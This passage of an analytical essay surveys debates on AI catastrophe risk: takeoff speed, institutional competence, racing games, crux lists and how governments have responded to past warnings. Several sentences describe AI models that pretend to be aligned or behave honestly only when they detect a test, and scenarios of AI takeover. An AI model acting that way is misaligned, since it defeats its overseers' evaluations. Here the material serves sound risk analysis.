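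Karnofsky turned his view into advice in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023). He preferred "playbook" to "plan" because a plan suggests that people will fail unless several things all go right. He described four kinds of intervention:

- Alignment research. If the first human-level systems turn out to be fairly easy to align, modest progress might make the difference. One convincing example of an AI system that only pretended to behave would also strengthen the case for regulation.
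- Standards and monitoring. A few companies might promise not to release or greatly enlarge a model with certain dangerous abilities until they can show that it is secure and aligned. Even a voluntary promise with loopholes could make recklessness embarrassing, and governments might later copy the standard and enforce it. The danger is that careful companies slow down while careless ones overtake them.
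- A successful and careful AI company. It could show others how to work safely and, with a lead of several months, use its own AI systems for a great deal of safety research. Karnofsky called this the trickiest option, because a company can always find a reason to hurry today so that it can do good later. He disclosed that his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic, where he later went to work himself.
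- Information security. If stealing a powerful model took months instead of days, the delay alone could be valuable.

Each of these is supposed to help even if people neglect the other three, which is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's six dimensions. If Karnofsky is right, a company that improves its security from poor to fair has already made everyone a bit safer, whereas on Yudkowsky's view it has achieved very little until it fixes everything else.

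Shulman raised a difficulty with standards that Karnofsky found reasonable and included in a footnote. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut the use of both by more than half, and the countries that carried on didn't come to dominate the world. But the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, was growing at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's resources could create the same danger within two years. Shulman concluded that unless regulation can block an explosion in AI abilities, it will delay one by perhaps three, six or twelve months. He thought the delay was worthwhile because researchers might use it to get alignment working.

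### Fixing problems as they appear

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, is more optimistic about institutions because he expects them to get practice. In an early sketch of how AI might develop, which Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, he expected developers to solve a slightly easier control problem, with slightly lower stakes, before meeting each new one. Customers have little use for a system that ignores instructions, so the worse a company's control methods are, the more it gains by improving them. He also thought that serious observers would see the larger danger well in advance and that governments would study it.

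By 2022, when he replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he had partly changed his mind and was more guarded than in the early sketch. He conceded that there might be no fire alarm, and that a strong consensus about the danger probably wouldn't form until AI systems posed a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe. He saw a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even with a consensus. He also accepted that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, in which case profit wouldn't force them to solve it in time.

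But Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much people could learn beforehand. Developers might get only one try at aligning a system that could take over the world, but they could first run thousands of experiments on weaker systems, which could also speed up alignment research. He also thought Yudkowsky was too dismissive of ordinary politics. If a project planned to use its AI to stop everyone else, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal act", Christiano expected governments to see it as a threat to their existence and to respond more strongly and effectively than Yudkowsky expected. He agreed that strict controls on AI would be an unusual political success by historical standards, but he thought their probability was much higher than the overall probability Yudkowsky gave to human survival.

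The pessimists' best reply is that people may learn the wrong lesson from practicing on weak systems. A commenter on Muehlhauser's 2013 post pointed out that rewards, punishments, trade and law can probably control AI systems up to about human level but not far beyond it, and feared that early success would make people complacent. For example, a company might spend five years getting steadily better at catching dishonest models, then train one that can tell a test from real use and so could behave honestly only during tests.

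Much of Christiano's hope for institutions therefore depends on technical questions. If AI abilities grow smoothly and strong systems fail in much the same ways as weak ones, an average company with ordinary commercial motives could learn what it needs. Otherwise, even a very good company might prepare for the wrong problem.

### Racing as a choice

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, disputes the view, common among pessimists, that no company or country can realistically leave the race to build AI. She argues that people make real choices about technology and that economic pressure is weaker than it looks. Her evidence includes valuable technologies that societies have held back for safety or ethical reasons, such as human cloning.

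She also thinks that people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every party has reason to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand without any enforcement, because people know that eating sand is bad for them. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill the people who built it, spreading good information might achieve much of what a treaty would.

She illustrates the point with a simple game. Two players each own ten units of value and decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. This is an ordinary arms race, and it is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then changes the rules so that if anybody builds, there is some chance that both players lose everything they own. Her rules give these average payoffs for one player, measured against keeping the ten units:

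| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | You build alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% (suicide race) | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In the top row, your best choice is to build, regardless of what the other player does. In the bottom row, it is never to build. In the middle row, your best choice is to match the other player. If they hold off, you get 0 by holding off and −1 by building, but if they build, you lose less by building too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will turn up.

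With Grace's numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Grace says she made up the numbers, and losing ten units is a very mild way to represent human extinction, so these thresholds are weak evidence against her argument, even though many moderates put the risk well below 45%.

In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a player gains W by winning the race and loses D in a catastrophe, and p is the chance that the winner's AI causes one. Building alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD on average, which is negative once p is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. So a government could think catastrophe fairly unlikely and still have no selfish reason to build alone.

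Each side still has to believe that the other will hold off. In the middle row of the table, a player should hold off only if they are more than 80% sure that the other player will too. In the 2026 model, less confidence can be enough. For example, a player who thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and would be nine times as bad as winning would be good needs to be only about 45% sure. The post therefore treats verification as the hard part of an agreement.

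Racing may be the wrong choice even when the risk is low. In a more detailed model, Grace assumed that unaligned AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. She also assumed that the rival was racing as fast as it could and was somewhat more likely to misuse its victory. In her model, the best choice was still to put everything into safety, because half of any safety work also made the rival's AI safer, and this was worth more than a chance of winning. The result depends on the rival using the research.

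A pessimist can accept this arithmetic and reply that the players don't see the payoffs that way. The economist James Miller, whom Muehlhauser quotes, imagined a racehorse that is unlikely to win, in a world that will end if she loses. A selfish gambler should bet everything on her, since he will either collect his winnings or have no use for money. An investor in a reckless AI company might reason the same way. An elderly head of state might also value winning far more than his citizens do, if he hopes that superintelligence will keep him alive.

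Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, thought that trying to slow AI research through regulation would fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also worried that it would turn AI researchers against people who work on safety. Grace found AI risk easier to explain than this suggests, and had successfully discussed it with several Uber drivers. A later review of her essay described a large shift among safety researchers, around the time the essay was published, towards slowing AI down as a goal, though the reviewer still had some reservations about the strategy.

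In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) concedes that companies are moving fast and say they are racing, but still argues that this doesn't make speed a good strategy. She compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and if they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by being first. Her argument supports a hopeful forecast only if the people in charge come to see this, because otherwise they will keep racing.

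### Ordinary institutions and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, don't expect the emergency that these arguments are about. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to change the layout and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous. On that timetable, courts and regulators could deal with accidents much as they have dealt with those from earlier technologies.

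Grace's essay gives an example that fits this view and shows that even an extremely valuable discovery can go unused for a decade. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the premise of sudden superintelligence. They doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will far surpass people, and think it more useful to ask how much power people give an AI system. They expect people to keep control with fairly familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of harm than restrict advanced AI to a few developers, which they think could make things worse by concentrating power. They still held this view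 later in 2025, when they renamed their newsletter after the essay.

Pessimists reply that slow adoption by hospitals and factories offers little protection from a system inside the company that built it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for regulators or cautious customers. If that research produced a much more capable system within months, most of the economy might still be using the older one.

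For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about institutions is hard to separate from their view of the technology. Yudkowsky could agree that courts and regulators would cope with AI that arrived as slowly as electricity. But if superintelligence arrived suddenly, the history of electric motors would be no reason to expect those institutions to cope.

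## How lists of disagreements separate institutions from takeoff speed

Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with the pessimists mixes forecasts about institutions and about how suddenly AI will arrive. Several researchers have tried to separate questions like these by listing them individually. All the main lists include takeoff speed, but some have dozens of questions about institutions and one has almost none.

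### Mapping the technical dispute

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) contains a diagram of fifteen hypotheses, with arrows from each answer to the scenarios and research approaches it favours. Three concern takeoff: whether AI abilities will jump suddenly on the way to AGI, whether they will jump after it, and whether a single AI system that improves itself is more likely than research automated across many systems. Cottier and Shah say that a sudden jump matters because it leaves people less opportunity to correct course.

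None of the fifteen is about whether companies are competent, governments can coordinate or anybody would slow down. The closest is "creeping failure". If AI gains influence gradually, people have a chance to notice problems and think about solutions, but at each step the economic benefits might outweigh the problem, until society depends on a system that can collapse or drift away from human values. The arrows represent loose flows of evidence and have no weights.

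A commenter noticed the omission and proposed adding the hypothesis that AI researchers will be cautious, sensible and competent by default. Shah had told AI Impacts that developers would probably fix safety problems properly, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter had the impression that many people at MIRI instead expected developers to patch problems superficially. In the commenter's view, technical facts determine how easily people could correct course, and whether they can be relied on to do it depends on non-technical facts. One of the diagram's makers replied that this seemed like "a real crux".

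The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) extended the diagram after a large literature review and discussions with experts. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains that the project's software links hypotheses and calculates how likely various failures are. Takeoff has its own part of the model, and *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* describes two ways it affects the risk. Faster progress leaves less time to catch an AI system that misbehaves. It also widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals, making it easier for the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition.

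Governments come into the model at that point, because a project can gain such an advantage only if "governing systems" fail to prevent it. Governing systems include governments, laws, norms and other AI systems. One way for a project to gain an advantage is to grow until it makes up more than half of the world economy. If it starts at 0.1% and the rest of the economy doesn't grow, it needs about ten doublings. Governments would then have ten months to react if the project doubles every month and ten years if it doubles every year, but how well they would use that time is a separate question.

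The model also includes a coordination failure that requires no technical mistake. In "Extreme Moloch", AI systems help people get what they want, but competition between individuals or groups destroys most of what they value. This could happen after a slow takeoff as easily as after a fast one.

The model is less useful for assessing the competence and willingness of the companies themselves. If an AI system is corrigible, which roughly means that it lets people correct it, the team expects people to be able to deal with dangerous behaviour as it arises. But a company could leave a perfectly correctable system running uncorrected because a correction would delay a launch. The software accepts probability estimates, so it can include weights. However, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the series of posts that introduced the model, presented it as preliminary, and the team's plans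 for collecting estimates from experts were still tentative.

### Open questions and a few numbers

*The Crux List*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), devotes much more space to institutions. On competence, he asks whether the people involved would notice that a new system was close to AGI, and whether regulators would choose measures that make AI less useful without slowing its development. On coordination, he asks whether nations would try to stop AGI together or compete to build it, and what would get chip companies such as Nvidia to cooperate. On willingness to sacrifice, he asks how much economic damage people would tolerate to shut down an AI system that had escaped control, and for how long they would switch off the internet.

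Warning shots, meaning harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe, have a separate entry, in which Mowshowitz asks whether companies would change their behaviour after one or whether everybody would move the goalposts and pretend it didn't count.

He also has an entry on takeoff speed, but most of its sub-questions are about people. He asks how speed interacts with races, how it affects collective decisions, and whether it might create strong economic or strategic pressure to carry on despite the danger. He also wonders whether speed is the right question, or whether it mostly reflects something else, such as the circumstances in which people create AGI.

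Mowshowitz doesn't answer the questions or say how much each one matters. He thinks his failure to reduce the list to a few core questions is informative, since "there is no compact central disagreement" and different people emphasise different things. This reasonably explains why the debate is so hard to settle, but a long list can also make every question look equally important. One reader offered to turn the questions into a survey, which would have helped with this.

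*List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page, breaks takeoff into smaller questions, including whether AGI depends on a few large insights or many small ones, and whether a developer can turn a small lead into a big one. The answers to these technical questions help determine how many companies will have dangerous AI at the same time, and therefore how many have to behave well.

Aryeh Englander's 2024 post *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* gives six examples of possible cruxes. One is the speed of the transition to human-level AI and beyond. Another is whether the world could organize itself to pause development if it received a clear enough signal, and how likely that signal is to come in time. The post therefore treats takeoff speed and willingness to slow down as separate cruxes, though a signal is more likely to come in time if takeoff is slow.

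Englander invited people to add probabilities, and one reader did so for six claims. The reader was at least 85% confident in each of the five claims about the technology. The sixth claim was that the world has no good plan for a period when very capable AI is widely available, and will probably have to muddle through, mostly by reacting to events. The reader put this at 75% and admitted to knowing little about governance. The reader's estimate of doom would drop "a lot" if international coordination turned out to be easy, and would rise a lot if the reader was wrong about how developers will train the strongest models.

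Another reader could think of four reasons why catastrophe might not happen: a disaster halts civilization's progress, governments ban AI progress, superhuman AI proves much harder to build than it looks and isn't worth the cost, or somebody finds an alignment method that works on superintelligent AI. The ban depends on institutions acting competently, and the alignment method might too, since the reader would find it more reassuring if society could also prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI without it.

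A third reader warned that people mean different things when they say alignment is difficult. Some mean only that an AI system might not do what its developers want. Others include what society does afterwards, such as letting superintelligent weapons spread until somebody starts a war. Two people might therefore seem to disagree about the technology when they differ only in whether they count institutions as part of the problem.

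These replies show that some people regard coordination as a crux, but there are too few replies to show how much it matters in general. Measuring that would require a study in which both sides give numerical estimates for the same questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute has attempted.

### What DeepMind's alignment team thought

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) reports how far eight members of the team agreed with each of the 43 claims in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. The members answered anonymously, and the published table sorts the answers to each claim from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't follow one person from claim to claim. They therefore can't check whether the members who doubted that the world would cooperate also expected AI abilities to grow quickly.

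The claim about coordination, which the team summarised as "The world can't just decide not to build AGI", was among the most controversial. One person thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult but that cooperation between Western AI companies was feasible and might be enough. Another agreed that cooperation was unlikely but pointed out that extreme circumstances can lead to extreme events in global politics. A third thought people might be able to gain time.

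Some of the eight rated the summaries and others went back to Yudkowsky's original wording, which matters because the original allows for delay. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, Yudkowsky says that if all the powerful actors hold back, they postpone the deadline for solving alignment but don't remove it, because weaker and weaker actors will become able to build AGI. He says only a complete halt to both hardware and software progress everywhere on Earth would remove it. So a person who expects cooperation to postpone the deadline by a few years could agree with Yudkowsky's full claim while rejecting the summary.

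The team disagreed more clearly with his claim that somebody must use AGI for a pivotal act. They accepted that the period of acute risk has to end, but not that a small group has to end it with one dramatic move. One member expected that only a tiny group would want a tremendously ambitious and dangerous AGI, and that the vast majority of the world would support not building it. This forecast is optimistic about political will. If it is right, the technical requirement is less demanding, because people who cooperate don't need an AI system powerful enough to stop everyone else by force.

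Seven of the claims were grouped under "civilizational inadequacy", and none was among the claims with the most agreement. The team mostly rejected the claims that nobody can train people in a security mindset and that a world on course to survive would already have a plan. They were divided on whether the AI safety field neglects the most lethal problems and whether too few people understand the risks. One member mostly disagreed that people stay optimistic until they meet hard evidence of difficulty, citing drug regulators and helicopter parents as examples of people's caution.

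Despite the heading, most of the seven claims are about what alignment researchers work on, how they learn and whether money can attract better ones. The results therefore don't show confidence in companies and governments. Someone could reject all seven claims and still expect the United States and China to race.

The team pointed out another weakness in the survey. People often agreed with a claim but not with what it implied about the risk, and the team thought it should have collected separate ratings for each. For example, two people might agree that governments can't prevent AGI forever, but one might think a two-year delay would be plenty and the other that it would be useless.

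The team drew cruxes from the controversial claims and listed smooth progress in AI separately from the difficulty of global cooperation. In a later comment, the organiser was somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation than a year earlier, because AI governance had made a lot of progress and many more people had acknowledged the risks. The organiser had hoped other groups would run the same survey, but apparently none did.

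### Why Shah thinks institutions matter less

In the 2022 thread, Shah told Arnold that disagreements about how intelligence works seemed far more important than disagreements about whether civilization is adequate. When Arnold followed up, Shah said that changing his mind about any of Arnold's questions would still shift his estimate of doom somewhat. His reason was that technical methods do more than institutions to make developers' oversight strong enough.

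A made-up scale from 0 to 100 shows how this could work. Suppose developers' oversight reaches a strength of 50 with ordinary institutions and 60 with good ones. A moderate who thinks the strength needed is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale puts the risk at 50% with ordinary institutions and 40% with good ones. A pessimist who thinks it is between 80 and 100 expects failure in both cases. Better institutions would lower the moderate's estimate by 10 points, whereas accepting the pessimist's view of the technology would raise it by 50.

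This ranking depends on how much institutions can add. Arnold had asked about safety processes and regulation, and doing those well would plausibly bring a modest improvement. But a halt that gave researchers twenty more years might let them reach 90. The moderate's estimate would then fall from 50% to 10%, and even the pessimist would see a 50% chance of success. So Shah's judgement is convincing for ordinary differences in competence, but much less convincing for whether governments would stop AI development altogether.

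### Four combinations of speed and competence

If takeoff speed and institutional competence are really separate, all four combinations of them should be possible and should lead to different results. To compare them, suppose that people have four years to prepare before AI reaches roughly human level, and that takeoff then lasts either five years or three months. Good institutions turn 60% of their time into useful safety work and poor ones turn 10%. Work during the preparation period is worth half as much as later work, because researchers can't yet study the systems that will be dangerous. These invented figures give the following amounts of useful work:

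| | Good institutions | Poor institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff (five years) | 50 months: people learn from early failures and tighten controls as AI improves | 8 months: warnings come, but people waste most of the time |
| Fast takeoff (three months) | 16 months: people rely on methods, laws and agreements they already have | 3 months: developers improvise, and survival depends on the problem being easy |

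With a slow takeoff and good institutions, companies can study each failure before they build a stronger system, and governments have time to replace bad rules. This is close to the future Christiano once hoped for, but it isn't completely safe. If alignment takes ten years of useful work, even these institutions will fail unless they gain more time.

With a slow takeoff and poor institutions, the extra years may do little good. A company that patches each problem just well enough to relaunch its product learns little from a long series of failures. Hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on the systems, so switching them off becomes more disruptive every year. Slower progress by the leading developers also gives others time to catch up, which means more of them have to behave well.

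A fast takeoff takes away most of the chance to react. No legislature will pass a new law and hire inspectors in three months. But a government that already has the power to stop a training run, and people who know how to use it, could stop one in a day. Companies could also have secured their models and agreed in advance on when to stop. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* has a separate part for alignment methods that developers get right before very capable AI appears. If these methods succeed, the speed of later progress affects them less.

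The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a passage that the wiki page *Industrial Revolution* quotes, concludes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering government and corporate policy. In a fast takeoff, the writer expects whoever has the first powerful AI to control the whole process. This is a fair point about where to direct effort, but a fast takeoff would make one company's competence more important. Outsiders could influence that company only through what they had done beforehand.

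When takeoff is fast and institutions perform poorly, the leading developer has no tested methods, no outside help and perhaps no idea that it is in danger. People could still survive if alignment turned out to be easy.

On these figures, if the problem needs twelve months of useful work, good institutions succeed and poor ones fail, whatever the takeoff speed. If it needs six months, only the combination of fast takeoff and poor institutions fails. If it needs three years, only slow takeoff with good institutions succeeds. So takeoff speed and competence are separate causes, but how much each matters depends on the other and on how hard the problem is.

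The comparison also depends on the value of early work. With the same figures, good institutions facing a fast takeoff do better than poor ones facing a slow takeoff only if a month of early work is worth at least 18% of a month of later work. DeepMind's team largely agreed with Yudkowsky that some problems might appear only once AI is already dangerous, which would make early work less valuable. But two members added that researchers could create or study similar problems in safer systems beforehand.

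### Where speed and competence affect each other

A government could slow takeoff by limiting the computing power companies may use, and a group of companies could slow it by agreeing to pause between models. As Shah had told Barnett, going slowly is something people would have to organise. The four combinations are therefore not equally likely, because competent and willing institutions would make a slow takeoff more likely.

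A forecaster can easily count the same pessimism about institutions twice. Suppose she expects a fast takeoff partly because she thinks no company will pause when its AI starts to improve itself. If she then raises her estimate of the risk again because companies won't pause, she has counted that belief twice. It is better to estimate how fast takeoff would be if nobody tried to slow it, and then ask separately whether anybody would try.

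Competence could also shorten the time available. *Is There a Valley of Bad Civilizational Adequacy?*, a forum post from 2022, suggests that as governments become more rational, the risk from AI might rise before it falls. The argument concerns policies that many economists would welcome: admitting more skilled immigrants, building cheaper and denser housing, especially around San Francisco, and producing plenty of nuclear and renewable energy. It goes like this:

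1. These policies would speed up AI by bringing talented people together, making experiments cheaper and attracting investment.
2. They would also speed up safety research, but not by enough to make up for the lost time.
3. The risk from AI matters more than everything else the policies would achieve.
4. So the policies are bad, and people who are worried about AI shouldn't support them.

The post's author found the conclusion very distasteful but wasn't impressed by the objections to it. One objection is that people worried about AI have little influence over housing or energy policy. Another is that AGI might come before any new policy had an effect, or so late that decades of stagnation would do more harm. Stagnation might also destabilize economies and governments, and so risk permanent decline.

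The second step of the argument is the most open to doubt. Suppose growth brings AGI forward from twenty years away to fifteen. Safety researchers would have to work a third faster to get the same amount done. If growth speeds up their work by the same proportion as other AI research, they lose nothing. The argument therefore holds only if growth helps AI developers more than it helps safety researchers. That is most plausible for cheap energy because, according to the post, large experiments probably do more for AI's abilities than for its safety. It is less plausible for immigration and housing, which could bring in safety researchers too.

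The argument also assumes that people would have used the lost years well. If institutions turn only 10% of their time into useful safety work, losing five years means losing six months of that work, while institutions that use 60% would lose three years. But the post acknowledges that a government competent enough to fix housing, immigration and energy might also handle AI better. A government that went from using 10% of twenty years to using 20% of fifteen would get three years of useful work instead of two. Whether the valley exists therefore depends partly on whether governments that get better at promoting growth also get better at restraining dangerous technology.

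## Whether warnings lead to action

People who expect governments to waste most of the time they have can still hope that a warning shot, such as a frightening accident, would change how governments act. Nate Soares doubts it, and argued in a 2022 essay that COVID-19 had already shown how governments respond to warning shots.

### The pandemic as practice for AI

Soares looked at gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains might become dangerous, while critics fear that an altered microbe will escape from a laboratory. In early 2021, Soares had urged effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, to improve how governments handle biological risks. He saw this as practice for AI. By the time he wrote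 the essay, he had drawn a gloomy lesson from it:

1. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so nobody could miss the warning.
2. Banning gain-of-function research would have been an easy response. Governments often pay for the research themselves, and Soares thought that little stood behind it except a few scientists who found it interesting.
3. Campaigners tried hard, and governments did almost nothing. They even went on funding the research.
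4. AI is a much harder case. Companies expect huge profits from it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. So anyone who is counting on governments to act sensibly after an AI disaster has to explain why good advice will carry so much more weight then than it did in 2021.

Soares considered two replies. One was that AI might need only modest help from governments, such as not breaking up a careful company just before it succeeds, but he said he didn't really understand this view. The other was that governments listen to senior people, and that those who worry about AI will be more senior in twenty years. He had some sympathy for this, though he doubted that sensible advisers make much difference.

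The third step of his argument is now partly out of date. In August 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky wrote in *Will there be warning shots?* that gain-of-function research continued largely unfettered around the world, and they suspected it might even have become harder to restrict because it had become a political issue. But they acknowledged in a note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. President Trump had signed an order to do so in May 2025, and funding agencies then suspended 40 projects.

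Permanent rules followed in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the US government will no longer fund work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways and seriously harm society. Borderline projects can still be funded after an independent review, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

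The policy is still much narrower than the global ban Soares had in mind. It controls only federal money, so private companies can carry on unless Congress passes a law, and other governments can fund whatever they like. It may also restrict the wrong research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks it could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

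For AI, the delay matters more than the flaws. Trump signed his order five years after the pandemic began, and the rules took another year. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, largely welcomes the rules but notes that most of the seven forbidden categories had already appeared in an expert report in 2004. One reader of Soares's essay wrote that activists normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform, and by that standard this one was on schedule. Governments can act on a warning even after campaigners have given up on them, but that is little reassurance to someone who expects AGI within five years.

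### What one failure can prove

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that COVID-19 is a single case, and that governments are so large and inconsistent that they can fail at one task and still succeed at a harder one. He thought this might justify something like a 10% hope that they would behave sanely about AGI.

A defender of Soares answered that his argument doesn't require governments to fail at everything. If AGI is harder than any problem they have ever solved, they will have to do better than they ever have. The pandemic was a rare chance to find out whether outside advocates could get governments to improve that much, and there may not be another chance as similar to AI.

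However, nobody in the discussion showed that advocates had made a serious attempt. Several readers asked which campaigns had failed and got few answers. One said that US lawmakers had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill, and thought that too few members of the public had pushed for the money. A British reader, unlike Soares, came away from the pandemic thinking that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. If few people tried, the response to the pandemic is weak evidence of what a large, well-funded campaign could achieve.

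Another reader expected governments to take AI more seriously than pandemics because they regard it as a matter of national security. Governments also have experience with some measures AI policy might require, such as imposing sanctions and restraining large companies. But security officials often respond to a frightening weapon by wanting a better one. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States created NASA within a year and set out to overtake its rival. That response to a warning was quick and competent, but a similar race to build AI would increase the danger.

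A few readers thought Soares had the wrong audience in mind, since a warning might work by persuading developers. It could lead to more alignment research, help safety teams get their methods adopted, or convince the leading companies to slow down for a year or two. An example from biology gives this some support. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. The US government didn't pause its funding for them until late 2014. But the researchers had no investors to satisfy, and they did resume the experiments.

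### How governments have responded to other dangers

Kokotajlo also asked for research into the best government responses to dangers like AI. He and other readers suggested several candidates, including some of these:

| Danger | Warning | Response and delay | How much people wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) | Two chemists predict the damage in 1974; British scientists report the ozone hole in 1985 | Global treaty in 1987, 13 years after the prediction and two after the hole | Quite a lot, for refrigerators, foams and sprays, but substitutes were possible |
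| Spread of nuclear weapons | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945; Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, after 23 years | Very much, as protection against attack |
| Chemical weapons | Gas attacks in the First World War, from 1915 | Ban on use in 1925, after 10 years; ban on possession in 1993, after 78 | Somewhat, though wind and gas masks made them unreliable |
| Biological weapons | Scientists' warnings in the 1960s, with no major disaster | US renunciation in 1969; treaty in 1972 | Little in Washington, much more in Moscow |
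| Y2K, the fault in computers that stored years as two digits | Programmers' warnings from the 1970s; wide publicity from 1993 | Huge repair effort in the late 1990s, just before the deadline | Not at all |
| Nuclear power accidents | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, March 1979 | Pause in licensing, new training rules and an industry inspection body within a year | Utilities wanted reactors, but demand was already falling and they could burn coal |

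One reader recalled that Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, had looked into past bans and concluded that things are easy to ban when nobody much wants them. If that is right, AI would be especially hard to ban, because so many people want it.

The ozone case fits this rule only loosely. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed controls for over a decade. But its customers wanted cold food and didn't care which gas was used, and the prospect of regulation gave producers a reason to develop substitutes. In 1986 DuPont came to support international limits. Demand for CFCs therefore fell partly because governments were about to restrict them. Much of what people want from AI, such as new medicines, might likewise come from specialised systems that couldn't take over, but that would help only if customers and investors accepted such systems.

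Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because many governments had strong reasons to want them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread, and they could pressure the allies they protected. They were much less successful at restraining themselves, and together they built most of the roughly 70,000 warheads that existed by the mid-1980s. A similar agreement on AI might keep new developers out while the leading ones raced each other. It would reduce the number of companies that have to behave well, but it wouldn't make the leaders more careful.

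Yudkowsky thinks AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. In his view, AI makes more money as it becomes more powerful, until at some unknown level of power it kills everyone. A government that gave up nuclear weapons lost security, but it didn't lose a growing share of its economy, and it knew which actions would set off a bomb.

The history of biological weapons shows that signing a ban can be much easier than keeping it. President Nixon gave up the American programme partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attack, so he lost little. The Soviet Union signed the ban, which didn't provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. The later treaty on chemical weapons does provide for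 inspections, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. An AI project might be easier or harder to hide than a weapons factory, depending on how many chips it needs.

Preparing for Y2K had two advantages that preparing for AI lacks. A bank that repaired its computers protected itself whatever other banks did, and everyone knew the deadline. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries that had prepared much less, so people still argue about whether the expense was necessary. A successful AI slowdown would leave similar doubt about whether it had been needed.

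Three Mile Island led to the fastest response in the table, although the accident released little radiation and probably killed nobody. Engineers could work out that a valve had stuck open and that the operators had misread their instruments, so the industry knew what to change. But it had failed to act on an earlier, less harmful warning. In 1977 a valve of the same kind had stuck at a plant in Ohio, and the operators had made much the same mistake. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions to operators, but the company still hadn't sent them out 13 months later, when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

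The public reaction was also hard to steer. The government approved no new reactors for more than thirty years after the accident, though utilities had been cancelling orders since before it. Coal supplied some of the electricity instead, and its air pollution killed far more people. A pessimist about AI might welcome a similar overreaction, but a frightened public could just as easily oppose a harmless use of AI and let the dangerous research continue.

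Sandberg's rule is therefore only partly right. Low demand means that a ban requires little sacrifice, but it doesn't make governments act quickly. Few people wanted gain-of-function research, yet the US government took years to stop funding it. High demand is a serious obstacle, but governments have sometimes overcome it when substitutes appeared or when the most powerful countries wanted everyone else to stop. In none of these cases did the most powerful countries give up something they wanted as much as they now want AI.

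### Eight conditions for a useful warning

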